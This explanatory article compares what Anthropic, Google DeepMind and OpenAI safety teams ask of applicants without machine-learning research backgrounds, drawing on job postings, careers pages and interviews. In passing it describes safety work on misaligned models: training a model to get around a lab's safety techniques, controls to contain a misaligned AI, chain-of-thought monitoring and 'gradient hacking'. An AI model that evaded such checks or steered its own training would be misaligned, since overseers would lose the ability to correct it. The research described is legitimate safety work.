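# What AI labs' safety teams say about hiring people without machine learning research backgrounds

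## What it means to lack a machine learning research background

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They use machine learning (ML), in which engineers set up a program, called a model, and adjust it automatically against large amounts of data until it does a task well, rather than writing out rules for the task. Each company also has safety teams that research or build ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

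Much of what the labs' safety teams do is ML research, so the obvious recruit has a doctorate in the field and a list of published papers. But each lab has said, on a careers page, in a job posting or through its staff, that people who lack some part of that record may apply anyway. How useful such an invitation is to a career-changer depends on which part they lack and where the lab made it.

### What a safety team does

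Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job posting from July, describes a team whose sub-teams do quite different things. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Some look for sources of misalignment in Gemini, the company's main family of models. A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Others study what happens inside a trained model (interpretability) or build controls to contain a misaligned AI system working inside the company. The team also advises executives on risk.

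A training experiment is the task closest to what outsiders picture as research. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* mentions the company's work on "confessions", in which a model answers a request and then reports honestly where the answer fell short. In outline, a researcher picks situations in which the model tends to invent facts or exploit a loophole, and has it produce an answer and a report. The researcher then rewards accurate reports using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, the researcher compares the new model with the old one on situations that were not in either model's training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes a more adversarial project, in which staff train a language model to get around the lab's own safety techniques and measure how well it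 succeeds.

Staff spend other days on evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves. The same Anthropic posting lists writing scripts and prompts that generate evaluation questions in bulk. OpenAI's Agent Safety team works on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, a new hire will search through incidents and turn real failures into tests that the team can repeat. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that staff have to build good evaluations and then avoid overfitting to them, which means tuning a system until it passes one particular test and little else.

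Some of the work involves hardly any research. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers, and one way to find them is to train a second model on the activations, which someone has to collect first. One representative project in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is a pipeline that gathers petabytes of activations (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and shuffles them. Shuffling matters because activations from the same document resemble each other, and training generally goes better when samples arrive in random order. An engineer who has moved very large datasets between machines at a bank or a streaming service would recognise most of this problem, even without ever having trained a model.

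AI agents now do part of the experimental work too. Anthropic describes a 2026 project in which its model Claude Sonnet 5 proposed fixes for alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, this automated research closed 65% of the early version's safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples from simple templates or public datasets. If labs come to rely on such systems, staff will probably spend less time setting up routine runs and more time deciding what to test and whether to believe the results.

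### The job titles

A lab hires software engineers to build and run software, and their job descriptions state no research duties. It hires research engineers mainly for their engineering skill too, but to build and run experiments or the systems those experiments need. It hires research scientists mainly for their research record, and they choose questions and design studies.

*Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short explainer, says that, loosely, scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments for those ideas. The scientist job typically requires a PhD, first-author papers at leading conferences, or both, while the engineer job does not. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, reaches a similar view of credentials using public job descriptions from the large AI companies. A research engineer can typically qualify with industry experience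 or a master's degree, but needs to be excellent at coding, systems design and running experiments, and to have a solid understanding of ML.

Anthropic's interpretability team has different research requirements for its engineers and its scientists. For its research engineer, Anthropic looks for five to ten or more years of building software and says that "no research experience is required". In its posting *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company asks for a strong track record of scientific research, in any field, and some previous interpretability work. A good back-end engineer could plausibly qualify for the first role but would not qualify for the second. Both roles have a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000 a year.

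The fourth title, member of technical staff, covers both engineers and researchers. Piskala reports that everyone in a technical job at Anthropic holds it, so it does not show what the company hired a person to do. Titles on job postings can also mislead. OpenAI's Alignment Science team advertises for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" in a single posting. Google DeepMind's July 2026 posting is titled "Research Engineer", but in the text the company offers positions for research scientists and software engineers. Applicants learn more from the duties and requirements than from the title, and people disagree about how much the daily work of engineers and scientists differs.

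### Four things an applicant may lack

"No ML research background" can describe people with very little in common. An applicant may lack any of the following, in any combination:

- a degree, whether in computer science or in anything else;
- ML experience, which means having trained, evaluated or debugged ML models, in a job or independently;
- research experience, which means having framed questions, run experiments and reported results, in any field;
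- experience of AI safety, which means having worked on the problem of keeping AI systems from causing harm.

A physicist with ten published papers may have a lot of research experience but no ML experience. Someone who trains fraud-detection models at a bank has ML experience, but may never have written up a result or read a paper on AI safety. A self-taught programmer who has spent a decade working on databases may have none of this experience and still be the right person to build a pipeline for handling a model's activations.

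The degree is the easiest of these to misread, because labs waive it and ask for it in the same document. In its Alignment Science posting, Anthropic tells candidates that they don't need formal certifications or education credentials, but later requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". The two statements are compatible if experience can fully replace the degree, which is probably what Anthropic means. It still expects applicants to have gained the knowledge somewhere, and in the same posting it looks for significant software, ML or research engineering experience, some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research.

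When a lab waives one of the four, the others still apply. OpenAI tells applicants to its Agent Safety team that they do not need prior safety or alignment experience, and welcomes people who only recently came to see the subject as important. But the invitation is for ML people who are new to safety, since in the same posting OpenAI looks for demonstrated strength in research engineering, ML engineering, quantitative research or applied model research, together with a strong intuition for how research on the most advanced models works.

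Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) follows the same pattern, with specific minimum requirements. The job is to make Gemini models safer through post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The qualifications do not include safety experience. The minimum is a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of work in ML algorithms and language modelling, and at least one scientific publication in an ML or AI venue.

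Not every safety posting waives a qualification. OpenAI's listing for a researcher on safety oversight includes a PhD or other degree in computer science, ML or a related field, four or more years in AI safety, and four or more years of research engineering.

### What each kind of source can show

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, reports that about half of the company's technical staff had no prior ML experience. This figure describes people the company actually hired, so it is better evidence than any statement of willingness to hire them. But it covers all technical staff, most of whom may not work on safety, so it is weak evidence about the safety teams. If those teams made up a tenth of technical staff, anywhere from none to all of their members could have arrived without ML experience, and the company-wide figure could still be about half.

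Job postings are closer to the teams, but the heading above each list determines whether its qualifications are required. Google's *Create a job description*, a guide to how the company writes its postings, defines minimum qualifications as "typically non-negotiable" and necessary for a candidate to be considered. Preferred qualifications describe an ideal candidate and are not mandatory. Google DeepMind's safety postings follow this format, so applicants can check whether they meet the minimum. In its AGI safety posting, three years of software development is enough to meet the experience requirement, though applicants also need a degree or equivalent practical experience and must have worked with research teams. Experience training large models and doing safety research is only preferred. In Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), every minimum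 qualification beyond a degree or its equivalent concerns software, and work on large language models is again only preferred. A software engineer who has never trained a model can therefore meet the minimum for that job and be considered alongside applicants who may also have the preferred qualifications.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly present their qualifications as preferences. Their lists begin "You may be a good fit if you" and "You might thrive in this role if you", and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. Outsiders can't easily tell which preferences a hiring manager would give up. A hiring manager may also consider ML experience even if the list does not mention it.

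Postings also change from one version to the next. One version of Anthropic's posting for interpretability engineers listed implementing and analysing research experiments as the first duty. In the version that asks for no research experience, the first duty is to build and maintain the infrastructure that the research depends on for training and running models. A programmer would judge their chances differently depending on which version they read. And a posting isn't a record of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single research engineer listing might lead to one hire, ten or none.

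In essays and interviews, staff explain what job postings leave out, such as why a team wants one skill more than another. Shah said in his interview with Wiblin that his team had come to need people who would do the obvious thing and get it working in the product, which meant more emphasis on software engineering relative to ML research. Shah leads the team and is in a good position to know, but this is one person's view at one time. He also said the balance had shifted within the previous year or two, so it could shift again.

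Employers' stated requirements can differ from their actual hiring, which only data on who got the jobs can show. The best evidence of how large this gap can be comes from outside AI. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) used a database of 65 million career histories to compare whom large US firms hired before and after dropping a degree requirement from their postings for 11,300 roles. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. About 45% of the firms made no meaningful change in their hiring, and technology firms were overrepresented in this group. Another 37% made a lasting change, and the rest slipped back after early gains.

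The study concerns degrees across the whole economy, so its percentages do not apply to a few small teams that may be waiving ML experience instead. The explanation from Sigelman and colleagues probably does apply. Hiring managers compare candidates with the other applicants, not with the posting, so they may still choose one candidate over another because of a credential that is no longer required. A safety team that waives ML experience but receives many applications from people who have it is in the same position.

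## What Anthropic tells engineers and what its safety postings ask for

Anthropic has been telling software engineers that safety work needs them since its first year. In November 2021 one of its engineers published an appeal. Safety research at the company was short of great engineers, more than of researchers, and several other safety organisations had reported the same problem. Anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major ML library should apply straight away. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which the project's maintainers review before they accept it. An ML library is ready-made code for building and training models. PyTorch is one.)

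The shortage came from a change in how people studied AI safety. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a broad range of tasks, gave them something to experiment on. They hoped that fixing its flaws would help them fix similar flaws in later, more dangerous systems. But experiments on a model that large need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to build software like that. Researchers could no longer write a rough prototype and have an engineer tidy it up, because the prototype itself now took serious engineering.

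The appeal set only two firm requirements, which were to be a great software engineer and to be easy to get on with. Many of Anthropic's engineers also knew distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) or numerical computing, could read current ML papers, and had thought a lot about AI safety. Several had just one of these traits, or none. "Great" is vague, as one reader complained, and the pull request was meant as a more concrete test of whether an applicant could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major ML library or fix a serious bug in it. Anthropic's staff spent their days doing similar work on the company's own code.

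This test doesn't require credentials, which helps career-changers, but it isn't easy. Another reader pointed out that a contributor has to know the library well enough to see what it lacks. Anthropic's engineer was willing to consider people without an ML career, but still expected them to know ML. When a software developer with almost no knowledge of ML asked how far away they were, the engineer estimated a few months of full-time study for someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability, and longer for someone who didn't.

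### The objection that most programmers fall short

One reply came from a self-taught web programmer who had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into ML or AI safety. The programmer wrote that people in the field kept calling the problem an emergency while implying that only the top 1% of programmers who could live in the San Francisco area could help. Redwood Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research, had just received about 500 applications for its ML boot camp. Even after expanding the camp from 20 places to 30, it turned away many applicants who seemed "very promising and competent".

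Nobody knows how many of those 500 could have passed the pull request test. But judging by the number, safety organisations seem to have had plenty of willing people, too few experts, and few ways to train the former to become the latter. Anthropic's engineer had meant to publish a second piece on how to reach the bar, but admitted that the subject was much harder than expected. Another reader, a self-described average engineer with more than five years' experience, asked for that advice.

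Passing the test also proves less about a person than it used to, because a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little step-by-step direction) can now do much of the work in a pull request. Anthropic has changed its application form in the meantime. In June 2025 the company asked candidates not to use AI assistants at all while applying. By April 2026 it wanted people who "collaborate thoughtfully with Claude", although it still hoped to learn about their own skills.

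### "About half" of technical staff

Anthropic's general advice to applicants is more welcoming than the 2021 appeal. In July 2025, Anthropic stated on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that it does "not require PhDs or previous ML experience". It also warned that some roles do expect ML experience and suggested that applicants unsure about theirs ask their recruiter. By November 2026, Anthropic had removed both the statement and the warning. It now writes that it cares about what people can do, "not where you learned to do it".

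In both 2025 and 2026, about half of technical staff had prior ML experience and about half had PhDs, though the 2026 page gave the share without ML experience. The number of brilliant colleagues said to have never gone to college went from "several" to "plenty". A career-changer would probably have found the older page more useful because of its warning.

Anthropic gives no date or count for its claim about ML experience, and it does not define the experience it means. A physicist who trained a few small models for a thesis could fall on either side. The figure is also weak evidence about recent hiring, because Anthropic was already using the current wording in January 2026 and has grown very quickly. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* reports a June 2026 count of LinkedIn profiles that found 1,680 engineers at Anthropic, 53% of them hired within the past year. In the extreme case,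 if everyone who joined earlier had arrived without ML experience, "about half" could still be true even if almost all of the past year's recruits had it.

The same profiles cast doubt on Anthropic's statement that about half its technical staff have PhDs. According to BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, only 13.7% of the engineers, or about 230 people, have a doctorate. For half of all technical staff to have one, Anthropic would need at least 1,200 technical staff besides these engineers, all with PhDs. That is possible, since researchers often have doctorates. LinkedIn profiles are also incomplete, and a shared title like "member of technical staff" makes engineers hard to identify. Anthropic may also have written "about half" when it was much smaller and never revised it. In an informal count from the company's early days, 12 of 24 technical staff had doctorates.

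Nine of those 12 doctorates were in physics, two were in philosophy, one was in biology and none was in ML. BestHub lists Google, Meta and Amazon as the engineers' most common previous employers, and about half of the engineers had worked for one of the biggest US technology companies. So "no prior ML experience" could describe someone with years of scientific training or a very experienced programmer, rather than a beginner.

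Even a precise, current figure would cover only the people Anthropic hired, not those it rejected. If, for example, nine in ten applicants had no ML experience and half of those hired had none, an applicant with ML experience would be nine times as likely to get a job as one without. Anthropic does not publish the number of applicants in each group, so the real ratio could be much smaller or larger.

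### How the interpretability job changed

Individual postings are more informative, and Anthropic has rewritten the one for interpretability engineers several times. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) put the interpretability team at 17 people in April 2024, after ten hires in 2023. Anthropic guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained model has learned.

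That same month Anthropic was looking for a research engineer with "significant software engineering experience", familiarity with Python and a wish to learn more about interpretability. It did not specify a number of years or list research experience, yet the engineer would design and run experiments and help develop new methods for understanding models. Anthropic explained that it badly wanted engineers because it thought the team's main obstacle, superposition, had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". In superposition, a model stores many concepts across overlapping sets of its internal units, so a single unit makes little sense alone.

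By June 2025 the job had become harder to get because Anthropic now wanted five to ten or more years of building software and "some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects". Both lines were still in the posting in January 2026. By 7 March Anthropic had deleted the line about research and added that applicants needed no research experience. The posting it was circulating in July had the same terms.

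Compared with the April 2024 version, the 2026 posting is about as open to people without research experience but asks for more software experience. The requirement for more years of engineering was there before the posting began asking for less research, so the 2026 version didn't trade one for the other. In 2024, a programmer with three good years of experience could have argued that this was "significant" experience. They would now have to rely on Anthropic's general encouragement to apply without meeting every qualification.

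Anthropic's explanation for the current version is that, as its research has matured, "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck". This is unlikely to be the whole reason for a change in early 2026, because the company had been describing much the same bottleneck since 2021. The new duties probably explain more. The engineer now builds systems for experiments instead of running them, and helps turn interpretability methods into safety audits of Anthropic's most advanced models, "with real deadlines and high reliability expectations". Someone who has kept a large service running for years has practice at meeting such expectations, and may never have needed to frame a research question.

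Anthropic also says which skills carry over. The team trains dictionary learning models, which break a language model's activations down into features that people can recognise. This requires running stable jobs across thousands of chips, as in the first big stage of training a language model. Researchers also need to change activations while a model is processing a text, for example by adding a "steering vector", a list of numbers that pushes the model towards some concept. Ordinary systems for running models don't usually allow this, so the team maintains its own.

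The work would be familiar to an engineer who already works on such systems at another AI company, while an engineer from a bank would know the distributed computing but not the models. Anthropic waives research experience in this posting. It lists hands-on work with PyTorch or a similar toolkit, and a grasp of the basics of language models, among the things strong candidates may have, so an applicant can lack both and still fit the main list.

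In the team's guide "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Sam Zimmerman writes that people who have mostly done engineering often need to spend time learning ML fundamentals and getting used to the peculiar difficulties of basic science. Academics tend to have little experience with large, complicated codebases. Zimmerman suggests that they fix bugs, add features or write tests for mature open-source projects, where experienced developers will criticise their code. This resembles the pull request test of 2021, but its purpose is to help people learn, and beginners can start with tasks that the project has labelled as suitable for them.

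### Four jobs, four different bars

In August 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team advertised a job even further from research, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The engineer will be an early member of a new group that will give researchers secure access to the company's most advanced models, manage petabytes of data and schedule work on large fleets of chips. Applicants need significant experience building and running secure, scalable infrastructure, but Anthropic doesn't specify a number of years or list ML experience, even as optional. The engineer will learn about the research on the job.

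The alignment job is also different. Its newest version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), is from June. The table lists what Anthropic looks for in applicants for these two jobs and in the interpretability team's research engineers and scientists.

| Job | Software | Research | ML experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, interpretability infrastructure | Significant infrastructure experience | None needed | Not mentioned |
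| Research engineer, interpretability | 5 to 10 or more years | None needed | Optional |
| Research engineer or scientist, alignment | Significant software, ML or research engineering | Some contribution to empirical AI research | Implied by the research |
| Research scientist, interpretability | Python | Strong record in any field, plus some interpretability work | Implied by the interpretability work |

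These differences have more to do with the jobs than with when they were posted. *Join our team*, Anthropic's list of vacancies from April 2026, includes the last three jobs in the table, all open at the same time.

Anthropic has not relaxed its requirements for interpretability scientists. In January 2026 it was still asking for the same record of scientific research, "in any field", as in April 2024, although it had rewritten the engineers' posting. Scientists from outside machine learning can therefore qualify, and most of the team had come from other careers, including physics, neuroscience and data visualisation, when it was recruiting in 2023. Applicants also need to have done some work on interpretability, which outsiders can do too. In 2023 the team gave replicating published results and running one's own experiments as examples of what would count. A biologist or a programmer could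 do either in their spare time, but the programmer would still lack the record of scientific research.

The alignment posting is the most likely to mislead a software engineer. Software experience alone can meet its first qualification, and by June Anthropic had relaxed the degree requirement to allow any "equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". But Anthropic still asked for research experience and familiarity with safety, as it had in January. It kept the request for research experience here when it dropped it for interpretability engineers, probably because people on the alignment team still run the experiments themselves.

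Applicants don't need a publication to meet the requirement for "some" research, because Anthropic lists writing papers only as something strong candidates may have done. The word "contributing" also suggests that they need not have led the project. An engineer who built the evaluation code for someone else's study could reasonably claim to qualify. Someone who has only read about alignment would first need to join a project, as a volunteer or through a placement such as the Anthropic Fellows Program.

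## What Google DeepMind and OpenAI ask of safety applicants

In February 2025 Google DeepMind opened a hiring round for its AGI Safety and Alignment team, the company's main group working on severe harms from AI. The team planned to hire mostly engineers at first. It invited strong software engineers "with some ML background" to apply for the research engineer job and did not expect engineers to have a PhD. Research scientists needed either a PhD or evidence of comparable research skill.

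The team had found that people often overestimated what it wanted. Applicants needed to understand the basic reasons for working on alignment and be able to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet, but they didn't need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts on the subject or have a plan for solving the whole problem. To test their reasoning, an interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", which means behaving in ways that steer how training changes it. The question has no correct answer, and the interviewer wanted to see how the candidate thought about something confusing. Candidates who didn't know the term could ask what it meant.

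So the team was open to people new to alignment and people without a PhD, but it still wanted software engineers to have "some ML background." That phrase is vague, but a programmer would need to have at least trained or tested a model to claim it, and training a few in their spare time could reasonably be enough.

Google DeepMind's ideal candidate for a new sub-team that would use interpretability to make products safer had ML engineering experience and some hands-on experience of interpretability research. Other vacancies were closer to ordinary programming, such as those in the team's small group of engineers who support the software its researchers use.

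### Why software engineering came to count for more

Rohin Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team needed more software engineering, because it already has plenty of ideas for making Gemini safer and the hard part is getting them into the product. Google DeepMind has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and being safe. A change meant to improve one of these can unexpectedly damage others.

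Shah wanted more people who would "land" obvious ideas, because most of the work after someone has an idea is building, testing and connecting software. For example, a researcher might write training examples that make Gemini refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Adding them to post-training is fairly easy, but the team can't use them if the new model turns out worse at something unrelated, such as translation. A safeguard that reads the model's activations and also changes the software around the model is harder to add because it involves several teams.

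In the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he says the team still cares about ML engineering, conceptual ability and research taste, roughly a sense of which questions and experiments are worth the effort. People who put a safeguard into a product have to test whether it works, and a badly designed evaluation can make a useless safeguard look good. A programmer with no ML experience could probably do much of the building but would need help with the evaluation.

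Shah's account fits what his team wrote before and after the interview. In the 2025 hiring post, he said that he preferred simple work done well to pursuing breakthroughs. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Shah contributed to all three sources, so they show that his view has been stable for about a year and a half, but not that others at the company share it.

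Despite the greater need for engineers, Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The team had received so many AI-assisted applications that it was less likely to make open calls in future. He also pointed engineers to the company's security team, which was recruiting for AI control, the work of monitoring and restricting AI systems in case they are misaligned.

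### The July 2026 call

The team made another open call seven months later. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that they have no single type of person in mind and think of everyone as a member of technical staff, though some people will lean towards engineering and others towards science. Applicants don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering skill. But researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, so someone who can only program has a better chance than someone who can only do research.

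The 2026 call no longer mentions "some ML background". Farquhar and Shah may have dropped the condition or taken it for granted. They say they mostly care how productive an engineer will be with coding agents, which suggests they put less weight on what a person can do unaided.

Farquhar and Shah put a lot of weight on commitment to the mission. Members of their team accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Farquhar and Shah find this commitment hard to judge from a CV, so they tell people whose past jobs had no clear connection to extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to change direction. A career-changer can meet this condition without any experience of safety work, but probably not if they think the risks are exaggerated, even if they are an excellent engineer.

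Farquhar and Shah also say they try to hire excellent people first and then adapt the team to them. This would help people with unusual backgrounds who may not match any existing job. But Google DeepMind adds in a footnote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that it is less flexible about this than it used to be because the team has taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

### What Google DeepMind's minimum qualifications rule out

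Google DeepMind's formal posting for the job requires three years of experience, which can be in software development. It also requires "experience working with research teams", a condition that Farquhar and Shah don't mention.

Google DeepMind does not say that the research must have been in ML or that the applicant must have done it personally, so a programmer who wrote data analysis software for a university genetics laboratory would probably qualify. A programmer who had spent ten years on a bank's payment system, working only with other programmers, probably would not. In August 2026 Google DeepMind advertised the job in the United States with the same minimum qualifications and a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, plus a bonus and equity.

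The bank's programmer could meet the minimum requirements for a different safety job. In April 2026, Google DeepMind was hiring a research engineer in London to help stop people from misusing Gemini, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. It required five years of software development, three years of testing, maintaining or launching software products, and one year of software design, but no experience working with researchers. The duties included designing ways to train the model to be safer, so someone who had never trained a model would have a lot to learn.

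A third research engineer job, also posted in April, is Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026). Its minimum requirements include experience in a "frontier AI research and development environment" and experience in "frontier model risk". (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Few people could have gained both kinds of experience without working at a leading AI company or an organisation that tests its models.

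Google DeepMind does not require a PhD even for the scientists who do this work. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience and two years of engineering, compared with five for the engineer role. But scientists, like engineers, must have worked in frontier AI research and development, which is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders than the degree.

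### OpenAI's research jobs

OpenAI's general advice is about as encouraging as Anthropic's. Its *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven" and says it is interested in people who have not yet specialised but have shown they can learn a new field quickly and produce results in it. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Executives Look For These 3 Key Traits in New Hires*, the OpenAI executive Mark Chen considers agency and adaptability more important than a PhD in AI. Chen joined in 2018 as a resident, without much formal training in AI. Both statements concern the whole company, and Chen joined when far fewer people wanted to work there.

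OpenAI's safety teams have usually been more specific about whom they want. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and said that people who had been successful in ML but had never worked on alignment should now "make the switch". OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer, Superalignment*, which has since closed, listed experience implementing ML algorithms but did not list a degree or alignment experience. The company was recruiting ML specialists from other areas, not people from outside ML.

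OpenAI looks for a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, data science, cognitive science or a similar field for *Researcher, Alignment*, the most academic of its current alignment postings. A cognitive scientist could meet this condition without having studied ML. But OpenAI also wants strong engineering skills, particularly in designing and optimising large ML systems, and a deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques.

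OpenAI's requirements for its Alignment Science team begin with "strong hands-on experience training, evaluating, or debugging large ML models" and don't include a degree. Someone who has evaluated large models but never trained one would fit this wording. OpenAI also looks for a strong record of solving technical problems, such as in programming contests, mathematics contests or systems work. A contest winner with no published papers could therefore be a good candidate, but would still need the hands-on experience with models. The company wants people who can work without close daily guidance, so it probably doesn't expect to teach a new hire the basics.

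OpenAI uses the same line about hands-on experience in postings for two other alignment teams, again without listing a degree. One team studies whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* welcomes direct experience of interpreting chains of thought but does not require it, and accepts people from model training or other kinds of alignment research. The other team develops ways to supervise AI agents, and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* also looks for experience of reinforcement learning, model evaluation or related ML research. OpenAI is flexible about an applicant's speciality within ML, but none of these postings suggests that applicants can come from outside the field.

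OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role involves building demonstrations of how AI systems could go badly wrong and turning them into tests. OpenAI calls a degree "nice to have but not required", but it wants four or more years in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security research, adversarial ML or a related safety field. It also wants a strong research record, which can consist of open-source projects or work inside a company instead of publications. A security researcher who never went to university could fit this description if they were also fluent in modern ML, but most software engineers would not qualify even though the degree is optional.

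The best research opening for a software engineer is OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations*. OpenAI will consider a "researcher or engineer" for the job and lists neither a degree nor ML experience. The person hired will design controls on what AI agents can do, such as boundaries that keep an agent away from data it has no permission to use, and then attack the system to see whether the controls hold. The Agent Safety team's other researcher posting waives safety experience, but it is for people who already have a strong record in ML or quantitative research.

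OpenAI wants "strong systems or security instincts" for this job and says that a background in AI control or security is welcome but not required. An engineer who has spent years keeping customers' programs separate on a cloud service would recognise many of the problems, even if they had never trained a model. They would still have to design experiments and evaluations. The salary, $380,000 to $500,000, starts higher than in any of the four alignment postings, so OpenAI is probably looking for someone very experienced.

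### OpenAI's software engineering jobs

Applicants for OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* role should have an interest in AI or ML, with "direct experience not required". They need five or more years of engineering at technology companies and should know web technologies, databases and at least one back-end programming language. The engineer will build internal tools that help researchers and policy writers label data and review model failures, with a focus on areas such as mental health.

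By contrast, OpenAI has asked applicants for a research engineer job on the same team for demonstrated experience in deep learning and in transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, and for familiarity with ways of training large language models. A web developer could therefore be a strong candidate for one job on this team and have almost no chance at the other.

OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* requires experience building and running services at a fast-growing company, but not a background in machine learning or safety. Applicants should have deployed ML models or be "excited to learn about modern ML infra". They should also have worked on content safety, fraud or abuse, or be motivated to work on present-day AI safety. The engineer will build systems that detect abuse and moderate content, and will fix them when they fail.

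These two jobs pay about $200,000 to $385,000, less than OpenAI's research jobs. The engineers mainly protect people who use OpenAI's products today, while the alignment teams study how more capable models might deceive people or escape their control. Someone changing careers to do alignment research could therefore join a safety team and not do any.

### Which gaps each lab accepts

The table shows which qualifications the three labs waive and for which jobs. "Not listed" means that the lab doesn't mention the qualification, so applicants may still need it.

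| Lab | No degree | No ML experience | No research experience | No safety experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equivalent experience accepted for the alignment job | Optional for interpretability research engineers; not listed for interpretability software engineers | Accepted for both of these interpretability jobs | Some familiarity expected for the alignment job |
| Google DeepMind | Equivalent practical experience accepted for all the jobs described here | Accepted for research engineers in AGI safety and in preventing misuse | Not listed for preventing misuse; AGI safety engineers must have worked with research teams | Accepted for the same two jobs, but not for loss of control |
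| OpenAI | Accepted for misalignment researchers; not listed for most other jobs | Accepted for software engineers who build safety tools or fight abuse | Not listed for either software engineering job | Accepted for Agent Safety researchers |

The labs that waive ML experience usually want at least three to five years of software work instead. These waivers therefore do little to help a physicist or biologist who has never worked as a programmer. Anthropic's interpretability scientist job suits them better, once they have done some interpretability work.

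## Research engineer, research scientist or fellow: the ways in for a career-changer

Anthropic advises anyone with an engineering background to apply as an engineer because, it says, they will do better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. It gave this advice in July 2025 and was still giving it in November 2026.

The advice depends on two claims, that engineers do research once hired and that engineers and researchers face different interviews. If both are true, an engineer who wants to do research loses little by applying for an engineering job and has a better chance of being hired.

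### How much research the engineers do

Anthropic points out that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. The first author of an ML paper has usually done most of the work, so first authorship is better evidence that engineers do research than a place further down the list. In 2025 Anthropic also argued that large models had "dissolved" the boundary between engineering and research. But it doesn't say how many of its engineers publish, or how many of those who do had already done research elsewhere. A database programmer and someone who left a physics doctorate to write software could both be engineers at Anthropic, and the second is more likely to become a first author.

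Anthropic has also become less emphatic about not separating engineering from research. In its 2024 posting for interpretability engineers, it wrote that "we do not have boundaries between engineering and research" and that it expected all technical staff to do both. By January 2026 it was using the same description of the company without that sentence. Companies cut standard text for many reasons, so the deletion alone proves little. Even in 2024, Anthropic hired for the two roles differently, wanting a research record from interpretability scientists but not from interpretability engineers.

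The jobs with the lowest research requirements also seem to involve the least research. Anthropic's interpretability engineers, for instance, now mostly build systems for other people's experiments. A career-changer who takes that job to become a researcher may have to find their own way to start running experiments.

### Why the interviews favour engineers

Anthropic said in 2025 that its candidates tended to have either a lot of engineering experience or very little, and that research experience was split in the same way, so it had designed its interviews around two groups. The programming interviews tested work that experienced programmers do every day. Candidates had to write, run and debug working code while sharing their screen, though they could look things up.

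None of this helps a scientist who has only written short scripts for analysing data. They would probably do worse in an engineer's interview than in a researcher's. Applying for the wrong role can also mean a long delay, since Anthropic asks rejected candidates to wait 12 months before applying again unless their experience or skills have materially changed.

When DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) recruited for two alignment teams in 2022, it called the boundaries between its jobs "blurry" but expected different things of each. Research scientists needed the most research experience and the best record of papers. Software engineers had to be the best at designing and building large programs with other people, and research engineers came in between. A capable research engineer could propose and lead projects, and one had recently been the last author of a paper, a position that usually goes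 to the senior person.

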